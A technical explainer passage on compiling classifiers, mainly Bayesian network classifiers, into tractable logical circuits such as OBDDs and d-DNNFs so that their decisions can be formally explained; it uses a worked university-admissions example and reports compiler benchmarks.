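# Formal explanations of classifiers compiled into tractable logical circuits

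## Classifiers as logical functions, and the circuits that represent them

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "approve" or "decline" for a loan application. Engineers usually build one by fitting a model to past data, such as a set of probability tables, a collection of decision trees or a neural network. Formal explanation is the branch of explainable artificial intelligence that answers questions about a classifier's decisions with logical guarantees. Typical questions are which parts of an input were enough for the decision, and what would have to change to get a different one. One way to answer them is to compile the trained classifier, which means translating it into a logical circuit that makes the same decision on every input, and then to compute the answers on the circuit.

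The method comes from knowledge compilation, an older field that studies how to convert a logical formula, once and with some computation, into a form that makes many later questions quick to answer. Hei Chan and Adnan Darwiche applied the idea to a simple probabilistic classifier in 2003, and *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) later used compiled classifiers to explain individual decisions. Better-known tools such as LIME and Anchor work on any classifier, but their explanations are approximations. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (Ji and Darwiche, 2026) points out that these tools don't formally guarantee that the features they identify are sufficient or necessary for the decision.

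### From trained model to function

An instance is a complete input to a classifier, with a value for every feature, and the class that the classifier assigns to it is the decision on that instance. If every feature has finitely many values, the classifier's behavior can in principle be written as a table with one row per instance. The table lists only instances and decisions, regardless of whether the model multiplies probabilities, adds weights or counts the votes of trees. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (Darwiche, 2020) builds on the observation that classifiers learned from data are often numeric inside, yet the function they implement is often discrete.

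Classifiers with numeric features can also be represented as logical functions. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) gives a decision tree over age and body mass index that compares age only with 18 and 40, and the index only with 25, 27 and 30. Patients whose values fall in the same intervals always get the same decision, so the infinitely many possible patients reduce to 3 × 4 = 12 cases. The same method works for random forests that decide by majority vote.

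A table with one row per instance soon becomes too long to write down. Sixteen yes-or-no features require 65,536 rows, and black-and-white images of 256 pixels require 2²⁵⁶. The compact alternative is to give each class a class formula, a logical formula that is true of exactly the instances in that class.

### The admissions classifier

A Bayesian network is a graph of variables with tables of conditional probabilities, which together fix one probability distribution. In a Bayesian network classifier one variable is the class and a set of others are the features. Given an instance x, the classifier computes Pr(c | x), the probability of the positive class c given those feature values, and compares it with a threshold T:

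f(x) = 1 if Pr(c | x) ≥ T, and f(x) = 0 otherwise.

The function f is the decision function. In the simplest Bayesian network classifier, naive Bayes, the features are independent once the class is known.

Shih and colleagues illustrate their method with a small naive Bayes classifier that decides whether a university admits an applicant. The classifier has four binary features: work experience (W), first-time applicant (F), passed the entrance exam (E) and met the expected grade point average (G). The prior probability of admission is 0.30 and the threshold is 0.50. Each feature has a false positive rate, the chance that it is positive for someone in the "reject" class, and a false negative rate, the chance that it is negative for someone in the "admit" class. The last two columns below, calculated from these rates by division, show the factor by which each observation multiplies the odds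 of admission.

| Feature | False positive rate | False negative rate | Factor if positive | Factor if negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W (work experience) | 0.10 | 0.04 | 9.6 | 0.044 |
| F (first-time applicant) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 3.5 | 0.375 |
| E (entrance exam) | 0.15 | 0.60 | 2.67 | 0.706 |
| G (grade point average) | 0.11 | 0.03 | 8.82 | 0.034 |

Take an applicant with work experience and good grades who has applied before and failed the exam. The prior odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 9.6, 0.375, 0.706 and 8.82 gives odds of about 9.6 to 1, which is a probability of 0.9057, and the classifier admits. Here are ten of the sixteen instances, with + for a positive feature and − for a negative one:

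| W F E G | Probability of admission | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| + + + + | 0.9971 | admit |
| + + − + | 0.9890 | admit |
| + − + + | 0.9732 | admit |
| + − − + | 0.9057 | admit |
| − + + + | 0.6105 | admit |
| + + + − | 0.5642 | admit |
| − + − + | 0.2933 | reject |
| + + − − | 0.2552 | reject |
| − − + + | 0.1438 | reject |
| − − − − | 0.0002 | reject |

The other six all lie below 0.13, so the classifier rejects them too. Four of the six admitted applicants have both work experience and good grades. Of the other two, one has W, F and E, and the other has F, E and G. Nobody else gets in. Writing WG for "W and G" and ∨ for "or", the class formula for admission is therefore

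WG ∨ WFE ∨ FEG.

This formula agrees with the probabilistic classifier on all sixteen instances. It contains no negated feature, so changing a feature from negative to positive can never turn an admission into a rejection. Functions with this property are called monotone, but many classifiers lack it.

### Literals, prime implicants and prime implicates

A literal is a statement about one feature, such as "G is true" or "G is false", written G and ¬G. A term is a conjunction of literals about different features, such as WFE, and a clause is a disjunction of such literals, such as W ∨ F.

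An implicant of a formula is a term that makes the formula true whenever the term is true. WFEG is an implicant of the admissions formula, but F and E are unnecessary because WG alone guarantees admission. A prime implicant is a weakest conjunction of literals that guarantees the formula. With binary features, this means that dropping any literal would break the guarantee. WG is prime because the classifier assigns less than a five per cent chance to an applicant with only work experience or only good grades. The prime implicants of the admissions formula are exactly WG, WFE and FEG.

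Implicates run in the opposite direction. An implicate is a clause that the formula guarantees, and a prime implicate is a strongest such clause. Every admitted applicant has work experience or is applying for the first time, so W ∨ F is an implicate. It is prime because neither half holds of everyone admitted: the − + + + applicant lacks W and the + − − + applicant lacks F. There are five prime implicates in all, and their conjunction is the admissions formula over again:

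(W ∨ F)(W ∨ E)(W ∨ G)(F ∨ G)(E ∨ G).

Negating each clause gives the prime implicants of the formula for rejection. For example, an applicant with neither good grades nor a passed exam is rejected regardless of the other two features.

When a feature has more than two values, a literal may allow several of them, as in "blood pressure is low or high". Ji and Darwiche give a classifier with three classes and three features, X, Y and Z, each with values 1 to 3. The classes contain 12, 11 and 4 of the 27 instances, and the formula for the smallest class is "X is 2 or 3, Y is 2 or 3, and Z is 3". The term "X is 2, Y is 2, Z is 3" guarantees that class, and dropping any of its literals destroys the guarantee. But it is not a prime implicant, because "X is 2" can be weakened to "X is 2 or 3", and "Y is 2" to "Y is 2 or 3", without losing the guarantee. A prime implicant must be a term that cannot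 be weakened either by dropping a literal or by allowing more values in one.

Conditioning a formula on a term means fixing the features that the term mentions and simplifying the result. For example, conditioning the admissions formula on W gives G ∨ FE, and conditioning it on ¬W gives FEG.

### Circuits and their properties

For large classifiers, a circuit takes less space than a formula because several gates can share one part. The usual starting point is negation normal form (NNF), a circuit of and-gates and or-gates in which negation applies only to single features. Any formula can be written in NNF, but NNF alone makes no question easier to answer. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2011; first published in 2002) identifies which extra properties make which questions answerable in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power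 of the circuit's size. A circuit is tractable if it has enough of these properties for the questions at hand.

**And-decomposability** requires that the inputs of every and-gate share no features. One can then check whether any instance satisfies a gate by checking each input separately, because settings that satisfy different inputs cannot conflict. Most of the literature calls this property decomposability and calls circuits that have it DNNF circuits. The formula WG ∨ WFE ∨ FEG is already and-decomposable.

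**Or-decomposability** requires that the inputs of every or-gate share no features, as in the product of five clauses above. This makes it easy to test whether a partial instance guarantees the class. If the remaining features can be set to falsify each input of an or-gate separately, those settings do not conflict and together falsify the gate, so the inputs can be checked one by one. WG contains a literal from each of the five clauses and therefore guarantees admission. WF does not guarantee it, because it contains no literal from E ∨ G. Darwiche stresses this form because it allows one to compute the complete reason for a decision in linear time. The complete reason is a formula that combines all the minimal parts of the instance that fix the decision.

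**Determinism** requires that no instance makes two inputs of an or-gate true at once. Without it, adding the counts of the inputs can count an instance more than once. WG covers four instances, WFE two and FEG two, for a total of eight, but the classifier admits only six, because the applicant with every feature positive satisfies all three terms and is counted three times. In a circuit that is both and-decomposable and deterministic, called a d-DNNF, one can count instances by multiplying at and-gates and adding at or-gates. The addition also requires smoothness, which means that the inputs of an or-gate mention the same features, and which takes little computation to enforce.

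Three further forms are special cases of d-DNNF. The most familiar is the ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD), a graph that tests features in a fixed order and shares identical parts. For the admissions classifier, let the order be W, G, F, E. The diagram tests W and then G. The answer is yes if both are positive and no if both are negative. If exactly one is positive, both routes lead to the same two nodes, which test F and then E, and the answer is yes only if both of these are positive. This diagram has five nodes, while the smallest diagram for the order W, F, E, G has six. On larger functions, the difference between orders can be enormous.

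A node that tests X, with α below its positive branch and β below its negative one, corresponds to the circuit (X ∧ α) ∨ (¬X ∧ β). This circuit is and-decomposable because X does not appear in α or β, and deterministic because X and ¬X cannot both be true. The node is also equivalent to (¬X ∨ α) ∧ (X ∨ β), which is or-decomposable. We can therefore write an OBDD as either an and-decomposable or an or-decomposable circuit.

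A Decision-DNNF still branches on a single feature at every or-gate, but it drops the fixed order and lets and-gates join parts that share no features. A sentential decision diagram (SDD) instead generalises the OBDD by branching on whole formulas. It follows a binary tree that splits the features at each step into a left and a right group. Each or-gate lists conditions on the left group, exactly one of which holds for any instance, and pairs each with a formula over the right group. With W and G on the left and F and E on the right, the admissions classifier becomes a three-way branch: if both W and G hold, admit; if exactly one holds, admit when F and E both hold; if neither holds, reject.

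The table shows which questions can be answered in polynomial time on each form. Its entries follow Darwiche and Marquis and, for SDDs, *On the Role of Canonicity in Bottom-up Knowledge Compilation* (Van den Broeck and Darwiche, 2014). Every "no" assumes that P ≠ NP.

| Form | Does the class contain any instance? | Does a given partial instance guarantee the class? | How many instances are in the class? | Do two circuits make the same decisions? |
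|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNF | no | no | no | no |
| And-decomposable NNF (DNNF) | yes | no | no | no |
| Or-decomposable NNF | no | yes | no | no |
| d-DNNF | yes | yes | yes | not known |
| Decision-DNNF | yes | yes | yes | not known |
| SDD | yes | yes | yes | yes, if both follow the same tree |
| OBDD | yes | yes | yes | yes |

d-DNNF and Decision-DNNF have a fast randomised equivalence test but no known fast deterministic one. Negation also matters, because explaining a rejection requires the formula for the rejected class. Swapping the two terminal nodes of an OBDD negates it, and SDDs can also be negated in linear time, but the compilation map lists no fast method for d-DNNF.

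Supporting these operations can require larger circuits. According to *Tractable Boolean and Arithmetic Circuits* (Darwiche, 2022), some functions with small SDDs require exponentially larger OBDDs, and some with small d-DNNFs require exponentially larger SDDs and Decision-DNNFs. Neither SDDs nor Decision-DNNFs are more compact in general. Darwiche and Marquis advise deciding which queries are needed, then choosing the most compact form that supports them. They add that a good target for compilation need not be human-readable. Explanations can be computed from a circuit without anyone reading it.

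### What compilation keeps and what it discards

A correct compilation preserves every decision, including the mistaken ones, but drops the probabilities. Audemard, Koriche and Marquis (2020), in *On Tractable XAI Queries based on Compiled Representations*, note that weights expressing confidence usually help to generate the circuit but do not appear in it. In the admissions example, the applicants at 0.5642 and 0.9971 both become "admit", and the formula does not record that the first was a close call. The threshold is also lost, since any value above 0.2933 and up to 0.5642 would produce the same formula.

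The class formula also leaves out the classifier's internal computation. Suppose an admissions office gives two points for work experience, two for good grades, one for a first application and one for the exam, and admits everyone with at least four points. This scheme uses no probabilities, but it makes the same decision as the naive Bayes classifier on all sixteen applicants, so it has the same class formula. "Work experience and good grades were enough" is a true explanation of both, so it doesn't reveal which procedure the office uses.

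Explaining a function is a different task from explaining the inner workings of the system that computes it. An applicant who wants to know what would have led to another decision is asking about the function, as is an auditor checking whether a protected feature can affect the outcome. Both questions can be answered completely from the class formula. An engineer who wants to know what a particular unit in a neural network responds to, or why training produced this function and not another, cannot learn this from the compiled circuit. Ji and Darwiche treat independence from the classifier's form as the purpose of class formulas. In practice, this independence means that once a classifier is expressed as class formulas, the same algorithms apply whatever kind of model it came from.

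Probabilistic circuits are closely related to the circuits described here and easy to confuse with them, but they represent probability distributions. *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) defines a probabilistic circuit as consisting of input nodes that hold distributions over single variables, product nodes that multiply, and sum nodes that take weighted averages. Decomposability and smoothness keep computation tractable here too, in this case exact probabilistic inference, which *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026) calls "a computational nightmare" in general.

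The admissions network is easy to write as a probabilistic circuit that has one sum node, with weights 0.30 and 0.70, over two products, one for each class. For an applicant with all four features positive, this circuit returns about 0.078, the probability of that combination of features. The decision circuit returns 1 for the same applicant, meaning "admit".

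## Compiling a Bayesian network classifier into a circuit

Listing all sixteen applicants was enough to find the admissions classifier's class formula, but a practical compiler has to build the circuit without visiting every instance. *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Chan and Darwiche, 2012; first published in 2003) describes such a compiler for naive Bayes classifiers. The compiler detects when two parts of the search must lead to the same decisions and explores only one.

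### Branching and merging

The compiler starts by branching on one feature after another in a fixed order, as in a decision tree. Once a branch has fixed some features, the remaining ones form a sub-classifier. In naive Bayes, each observation multiplies the odds by its own factor, regardless of the other observations. The fixed features therefore affect the sub-classifier only through the resulting odds, so the sub-classifiers of two branches that have fixed the same features can differ only in that one number.

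Different odds can produce the same decisions. The admissions classifier, with its features in the order W, G, F, E, is an example. The prior odds of admission are 0.429. The exam and the first-time application together multiply the odds by 9.33 if both F and E are positive, by 2.47 if only F is, by 1.00 if only E is, and by 0.265 if neither is. The threshold of 0.50 corresponds to odds of 1, so dividing 1 by each factor gives the odds an applicant needs before F and E are considered: 0.107, 0.405, 1.00 and 3.78. These four cut-offs divide the odds into five intervals, so there are only five possible sub-classifiers over F and E. In the table, each interval includes its lower end and excludes its upper end.

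| Odds before F and E | Who gets in | Branches in the interval |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.107 | nobody | W and G both negative (0.0006) |
| 0.107 to 0.405 | applicants with both F and E | only W positive (0.139); only G positive (0.168) |
| 0.405 to 1.00 | applicants with F | none |
| 1.00 to 3.78 | applicants with F or E | none |
| 3.78 or more | everyone | W and G both positive (36.3) |

Applicants with only work experience and applicants with only good grades fall in the same interval, so the compiler can send both branches to the same node.

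The compiler can find this out without the whole table by computing a node's interval from the intervals of its children. Suppose it first explores the branch with W positive and G negative, where the odds are 0.139. If F is positive, the odds rise to 0.485 and the decision depends on the exam, as it would for any odds from 0.375 up to 1.417. If F is negative, the odds fall to 0.052 and even a passed exam is not enough, as would be the case for any odds below 0.375. The compiler divides these bounds by the factors for F to express them in terms of the odds before F. The first condition becomes "from 0.107 up to 0.405" and the second becomes "below 1", so both hold on [0.107, 0.405). The compiler stores the node with this interval. When it later reaches the branch with W negative and G positive, the odds are 0.168, which lies in the stored interval, so it reuses the node without exploring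 F or E again.

The result is the five-node OBDD described earlier. The compiler initially produces four more test nodes, because it also tests F and E on the two branches where W and G already determine the classification. Deleting every test whose outcomes all lead to the same node removes these four. On larger classifiers, Chan and Darwiche found that this step usually shrank the diagram by less than 5 per cent, and they left it out of their algorithm.

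The interval at the root shows how far the prior could move without changing any decision. For the admissions classifier, it runs from odds of 0.331 to 1.033, so the prior probability of admission could lie anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.51. Chan and Darwiche work out a similar case with three pregnancy tests, a prior probability of 0.87 and a threshold of 0.9, where the prior could lie anywhere from 0.684 to 0.970. The classifier would also make the same decisions if the urine test's false negative rate fell from 0.27 to 0.10 and its false positive rate from 0.107 to 0.05.

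### How large the diagram can get

Consider the level of the diagram that the compiler reaches after k of n binary features. It has at most as many nodes as there are paths to it, which is 2ᵏ. It also has at most as many nodes as there are different sub-classifiers over the remaining n − k features. Those features have 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ settings with one cut-off each, and that many cut-offs leave at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ + 1 intervals. The whole diagram therefore has at most

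Σ min(2ᵏ, 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ + 1), summed over k = 0, 1, …, n

nodes, including the two terminal ones. The number of paths grows with k while the number of possible sub-classifiers shrinks, and the two meet about halfway down, near 2^(n/2). If features have up to b values, the number of nodes is O(b^(n/2)), which means that it grows no faster than a constant times b^(n/2), and the compiler needs O(n·b^(n/2)) time. For the admissions classifier the sum is 12, and the diagram before clean-up has 11 nodes.

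Halving the exponent makes a large practical difference. Thirty binary features have about a billion possible instances, but the bound on the diagram's size is 98,317 nodes. Chan and Darwiche estimated that their method could handle classifiers with up to 50 features. They also measured diagram sizes for classifiers trained on public data sets. Many features in these data sets have more than two values, so the 22 features of the mushroom data have far more possible instances than the 36 features of the chess data.

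| Data set | Features | Instances | Bound on nodes | Smallest diagram found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional votes | 16 | 65,536 | 774 | 396 |
| Heart scans (spect) | 22 | 4 × 10⁶ | 6,153 | 609 |
| Chess endgames (kr-vs-kp) | 36 | 1 × 10¹¹ | 917,488 | 59,905 |
| Mushrooms | 22 | 1 × 10¹⁴ | 1 × 10⁸ | 43,638 |

A diagram of about 60,000 nodes took less than five seconds to build. Feature order had only a moderate effect on size, and the worst order tried gave a diagram at most about twice as large as the best.

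Classifiers with random parameters compiled less compactly. With 30 features and a good order, their diagrams averaged about 50,100 nodes, roughly half the bound. Each additional five features multiplied the size by about 5.7, or 2^2.5, so size still grew roughly as 2^(n/2). Chan and Darwiche attribute the better results on real data to probability tables with many zeros and ones.

No better way of merging could bring every diagram down to polynomial size. Taking logarithms turns a product of factors into a sum of weights, so a naive Bayes classifier over binary features compares a weighted sum with a threshold. *A New Look at BDDs for Pseudo-Boolean Constraints* (Abío, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues, 2014) studies OBDDs for such sums and uses the same kind of interval. It also reproduces a family of sums from Hosaka, Takenaga and Yajima (1994) whose OBDDs have exponential size under every variable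 order.

An OBDD can be small even when the weights are large. Abío and colleagues give the constraints 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₃ ≤ 5 and 30001x₁ + 19999x₂ + 39998x₃ ≤ 50007. The same settings of the three variables satisfy both, so the two constraints have the same OBDD. Their construction runs in time polynomial in the size of the diagram, so for a given variable order, a weighted sum is slow to compile only when its diagram is large.

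### Why even naive Bayes is hard to compile

Shih and colleagues proved that compiling a naive Bayes classifier into an OBDD is NP-hard. A compiler that always finished in polynomial time could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, which most computer scientists think impossible. Their proof starts from number partitioning, the problem of deciding whether positive whole numbers a₁, …, aₙ can be split into two groups with equal sums.

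The proof turns any such list into a naive Bayes classifier with equal class priors and one binary feature for each number. A positive value of feature i adds aᵢ to the log-odds, and a negative value subtracts aᵢ. The log-odds of an instance are then the sum of the numbers with positive features minus the sum of those with negative features, which is zero exactly when the instance splits the list into two parts with equal sums.

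Now flip every feature of an instance. Its log-odds change sign, so the instances come in pairs with opposite log-odds. If no equal split exists, one member of each pair is above zero and the other below, and the classifier puts exactly half of all instances in the positive class. If an equal split exists, both members of its pair have log-odds of zero. A classifier that accepts at a probability of at least 0.5 puts both in the positive class, which then contains more than half of the instances. (Shih and colleagues use a strict threshold in the proof, so in their version the positive class contains fewer than half.)

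For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the eight instances have log-odds of 6, 4, 2, 0, 0, −2, −4 and −6. Five instances, more than half, are positive (log-odds of at least zero) because the equal split 1 + 2 = 3 produces the two zeros. For 1, 2 and 4, the log-odds are 7, 5, 3, 1 and their negatives, so exactly four instances are positive and no equal split exists. One can count the positive instances of an OBDD in time linear in its size. Anyone who could build the OBDD in polynomial time could therefore solve number partitioning, which is NP-complete, in polynomial time.

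However, the hard cases are unusual classifiers. Mertens (2003), in *The Easiest Hard Problem*, explains that number partitioning is hard only if the numbers can be exponentially large compared with how many there are. When none of the n numbers exceeds A, a simple algorithm solves the problem in time polynomial in n and A. Small weights also limit the size of a diagram. If all weights are whole numbers up to A, the log-odds can take at most 2nA + 1 values at any level, so no level needs more nodes than that. An admissions office that gives each applicant a few points per feature will therefore get a small diagram.

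The proof also depends on how the classifier's parameters are written down. A weight of one million has seven digits, but the corresponding probability differs from 1 by about e^(−1,000,000) and takes more than 400,000 digits to write out. A reduction that had to write out such probabilities would not run in polynomial time. *A Tractable Inference Perspective of Offline RL* (2023) addresses this in a footnote to a similar proof by assuming that the model stores log probabilities.

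Chubarian and Turán's *Interpretability of Bayesian Network Classifiers* shows how to build an approximate OBDD for a naive Bayes classifier, with size polynomial in the number of features, the precision of the probabilities and 1/ε. Here ε is the largest permitted probability that the diagram and the classifier disagree on an instance drawn from the classifier's own distribution. The result also covers tree-augmented naive Bayes, in which each feature may depend on one other feature besides the class. However, an explanation computed from an approximate diagram is guaranteed to be correct only for the diagram, which may disagree with the classifier on the instance being explained.

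### Networks with hidden variables

In naive Bayes, a single number, the odds of the class, summarises all the features seen so far, but this isn't true of most Bayesian networks. If a hidden variable such as an applicant's diligence affects both grades and exam results, good grades change the chance of a passed exam even among applicants of the same class. The odds of admission given the grades then leave out some of the information the grades give about the exam.

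Shih and colleagues first extended the method to latent-tree classifiers, which are trees with the class at the root, the features at the leaves and hidden variables in between. Once the compiler has read every feature below a child of the root, it can remove that subtree and adjust the class prior, which leaves a smaller latent tree. It can therefore merge branches at the end of each subtree, but within a subtree it must enumerate the combinations of feature values.

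To keep that enumeration short, the algorithm always processes the child with the fewest features next. If i features have already been processed, this child has at most half of the remaining n − i. After merging, there are at most min(bⁱ, bⁿ⁻ⁱ) different sub-classifiers, and the enumeration multiplies this number by up to b^((n−i)/2). The product is largest at i = n/2, where it equals b^(n/2) · b^(n/4), so the diagram has size O(b^(3n/4)). If the features are spread evenly over the children of the root, the bound improves to O(b^(n/2)), the same as for naive Bayes.

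*Compiling Bayesian Network Classifiers into Decision Graphs* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2019) extends compilation to networks of arbitrary structure. *Explaining Classifiers* (Shih, 2019), a master's thesis, describes the same compiler for binary features. The compiler searches for a binary hidden variable H that separates the features into an earlier group U and a later group V, meaning that once H is known, the class C and the features in U give no further information about those in V. After fixing U to values u, the compiler can build a smaller network in which H depends directly on C. Two tables in this network need new numbers, Pr(C | u) for the class and Pr(H | C, u) for the hidden variable. For every setting of V, the smaller network makes the same decision as the original network does given u and that setting.

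To recognise equivalent sub-classifiers, the compiler needs a replacement for the odds. Write T for the threshold and, for each value h of the hidden variable, let

a(h) = Pr(c, h | u) − T · Pr(h | u).

The classifier puts an instance with later features v in the positive class exactly when

a(1) · Pr(v | H=1) + a(0) · Pr(v | H=0) ≥ 0.

If a(1) and a(0) are both positive, the decision is positive whatever v is, and if both are negative, it is negative. If they have opposite signs, the decision depends on how much more likely v is under one value of H than under the other. The only facts about u that matter here are which of the two numbers is positive and the ratio between them. Two sub-classifiers over the same features are equivalent if the same number is positive in both and the ratios fall in the same interval. The compiler stores these intervals and searches them as Chan and Darwiche's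 compiler does with odds.

A block ordering divides the features into consecutive blocks so that a suitable H exists at every boundary between blocks. The compiler branches on every feature but merges only at the boundaries. A block with p features begins with at most about 2ᵐ different sub-classifiers, where m is the smaller of the number of features before the block and the number still to be read. Each of these can expand into 2ᵖ branches within the block, so large blocks near the middle of the ordering can produce very many branches. A greedy search looks for an ordering with small blocks.

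Shih gives two families of networks for which this works well. One is a ladder, a chain of hidden variables with two features attached to each. The other consists of separate clusters of features that meet at one hidden variable. In both, the diagram has O(2^(n/2)) nodes, as in naive Bayes, although the features are not independent given the class. If no variable separates a network's features, they all form a single block, and the compiler has to enumerate every instance.

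### Deciding early with a feature tree

The 2019 compiler can only split a network at one binary variable and only handle two classes. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Zhang and Darwiche, 2026) removes both restrictions. Its compiler saves work by detecting when the features read so far already determine the decision, rather than by searching for equivalent sub-classifiers.

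The compilation begins with a jointree, a standard data structure for exact inference in Bayesian networks. Each node of a jointree is a cluster of network variables, and each edge has a separator, the set of variables shared by the clusters at its two ends. Once the values of a separator are known, the variables found only on one side of the edge are independent of those found only on the other. The width of a jointree is the size of its largest cluster minus one, and the computation needed for inference grows exponentially with the width. A feature tree is a connected part of the jointree that contains the class variable and all the features.

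Some edges of the feature tree have a separator S that contains neither the class variable nor any feature. Such an edge splits the features into a group U on the same side as the class and a group V on the far side. For any class y, any values u and v of the two groups, and with s running over the values of S,

Pr(y, u, v) = Σₛ Pr(y, u, s) · Pr(v | s).

Suppose the compiler is working on the formula for class yᵢ and wants to compare it with a rival class yⱼ. For each s it computes the difference

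Δ(s) = Pr(yᵢ, u, s) − Pr(yⱼ, u, s).

Class yᵢ beats yⱼ on the complete instance only if the sum of Δ(s) · Pr(v | s) over all s is positive. Because the probabilities Pr(v | s) are never negative, yᵢ cannot beat yⱼ if no Δ(s) is positive, whatever values the remaining features take. The compiler can then rule out yᵢ for every instance that contains u. If every Δ(s) is positive for every rival class, yᵢ wins on all those instances. In either case the compiler stops exploring the branch.

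For example, let S be a binary variable that records whether an applicant is well prepared. Suppose the joint probabilities with "admit" are 0.20 for prepared and 0.05 for unprepared applicants, and those with "reject" are 0.10 and 0.02. The differences, 0.10 and 0.03, are both positive, so the classifier admits the applicant whatever the other features are. If the probabilities for unprepared applicants are instead 0.01 with "admit" and 0.04 with "reject", the differences are 0.10 and −0.03, and the test is inconclusive. The classifier then admits the applicant if the remaining features have probability 0.4 for prepared applicants and 0.5 for unprepared ones, because 0.10 × 0.4 exceeds 0.03 × 0.5. It rejects the applicant if those probabilities are 0.1 and 0.5.

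The test may miss some partial instances that fix the decision, because it doesn't check which values of V are possible. It also cannot be applied to a naive Bayes classifier, where the features are connected only through the class and every separator therefore contains the class. Chan and Darwiche's intervals remain the better tool for naive Bayes.

The compiler works through the feature tree from the class variable outward. At each node, it lists the settings of the features in the left subtree. For each setting, it updates the probabilities, applies the sign test and, if the test is inconclusive, calls itself on the right subtree. It then joins the setting and the returned circuit with an and-gate, and joins the results for all the settings with an or-gate. The circuit is and-decomposable because the left and right subtrees share no features. The compiler also stores the settings and probabilities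 of each left subtree to reuse them on other branches.

This circuit represents the instances outside class yᵢ. Negating it gives the class formula, and the negation is simple: replace every and-gate by an or-gate and vice versa, and negate every literal. The size stays the same, and and-decomposability turns into or-decomposability, the property needed to compute the complete reason in linear time. In the admissions example, the formula for rejection is

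¬W¬F ∨ ¬W¬E ∨ ¬W¬G ∨ ¬F¬G ∨ ¬E¬G,

in which no and-gate mentions a feature twice. Negating it gives back the product of five clauses from the previous section.

The 2019 compiler outputs an OBDD, which also has an or-decomposable form and so supports the same explanations. The OBDD also supports counting and equivalence tests, which Zhang and Darwiche do not guarantee for their circuits.

To handle several classes, the compiler runs once for each class and compares that class with all the others. Chan and Darwiche foresaw that their own method would become more complicated in this case. With three classes, a single number can no longer summarise a branch, so the interval becomes a two-dimensional region, and the dimension rises further with more classes. The sign test needs no such change, because a class is ruled out once there is one other class it cannot beat.

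### What the complexity bound covers

Zhang and Darwiche show that their algorithm takes time O(n·exp(w)), where n is now the number of variables in the network and w, which they call the compilation width, is the largest of three quantities. The first is the width of the jointree. The second is the size of a node's cluster plus the number of features outside its subtree, maximized over the nodes that the compiler reaches by always going right. The third is the width of a left subtree plus the number of features inside it, maximized over the left subtrees.

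For comparison, enumerating all instances and running inference on each has an exponent equal to the number of features plus the jointree width. The averages below use all leaf variables as features.

| Network | Features | Jointree width | Exponent for enumeration | Average compilation width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| win95pts | 16 | 9 | 25 | 17.1 |
| cpcs54 | 13 | 14 | 27 | 18.1 |
| andes | 22 | 18 | 40 | 27.7 |

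With binary variables, a reduction from 40 to 27.7 corresponds to a factor of about 5,000. But the compilation width is never smaller than the number of features, because the last node on the rightmost path has nearly all of them outside its subtree and the rest in its own cluster. The worst-case guarantee is therefore weaker than the O(2^(n/2)) that block orderings achieve on ladders and clusters. The bound assumes that the sign test never succeeds, so it excludes any gain from early decisions, which has to be measured.

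### The benchmark

Zhang and Darwiche measured it on five networks also used in the 2019 paper, including win95pts, which diagnoses printer problems, and andes, which comes from a physics tutoring system. Each problem combines a network, a set of features, a class variable and a threshold. They used two thresholds for each combination of the other three, 0.5 and the average probability of the class over all instances. The average usually makes the two classes more equal in size.

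| Network | Variables | Features | Class variables | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| win95pts | 76 | 16 | 33 | 66 |
| cpcs54 | 54 | 13 | 12 | 24 |
| andes | 223 | 19 or 22 | 86 | 344 |
| tcc4e | 98 | 27 or 30 | 16 or 15 | 62 |
| emdec6g | 168 | 29 | 29 | 58 |

Both compilers ran on the same type of processor with a limit of four hours per problem. The 2019 compiler finished 166 of the 554 problems (30 per cent), and the new one finished 492 (89 per cent). The programming languages are unlikely to explain the gap, since the old program is in Java and the new one is in Python, which is usually slower. The totals depend heavily on one network, andes, which supplies 62 per cent of the problems.

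Zhang and Darwiche also compare times and circuit sizes on four andes problems from the 2019 paper, named after their class variables.

| Class variable | Nodes, 2019 compiler | Nodes, 2026 compiler | Time, 2019 compiler | Time, 2026 compiler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TK | 47 | 5 | 3.3 hours | 12 seconds |
| CNBG | 2,893 | 2,453 | 6.8 hours | 30 seconds |
| VKE | 2,107 | 1,725 | 7.6 hours | 4.4 minutes |
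| MDA | 5,454 | 2,894 | 7.4 hours | 32 minutes |

The new compiler is between 14 and almost 1,000 times as fast on these problems, and its circuits are somewhat smaller. The circuits are also far smaller than the sets of instances they represent. The one for CNBG has 2,453 nodes and represents a class with 1,719,892 of the 4,194,304 possible instances. The exact speed-ups are somewhat uncertain, because the old times were published in 2019 and three of the four exceed the four-hour limit, so they evidently come from the original run on a different machine. The two publications also count the features of andes differently, 24 in Shih's thesis and 22 in the new paper. The benchmark totals are better evidence that the new method is faster, because both programs ran under the same conditions.

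The experiments cover only fairly small classifiers. No problem has more than 30 features, and the two networks with the most leaf variables use only some of them as features, at most 30 of 60 for tcc4e and 29 of 117 for emdec6g. The old compiler can only process binary class variables, so every class variable in the benchmark is binary, and the experiments don't measure how compilation time grows with the number of classes. The paper's only classifier with more than two classes is a small diagnostic example with three disease types and 18 possible instances.

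## Compiling random forests and binary neural networks

Compilers for Bayesian networks have to search for a class formula, because the network stores only probabilities. A decision tree needs no search. Each path from the root to a leaf is a conjunction of test outcomes, and the disjunction of all paths that end in a class is the formula for that class. Darwiche reads off the formula in this way for the tree over age and body mass index mentioned earlier. The tree answers "yes" for patients who satisfy

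(age under 18 and index at least 30) ∨ (age from 18 up to 40 and index at least 27) ∨ (age at least 40 and index at least 25),

which covers 6 of the 12 combinations of intervals.

The paths to "no" give the same formula in or-decomposable form. Negating each of them and joining the results with "and" gives

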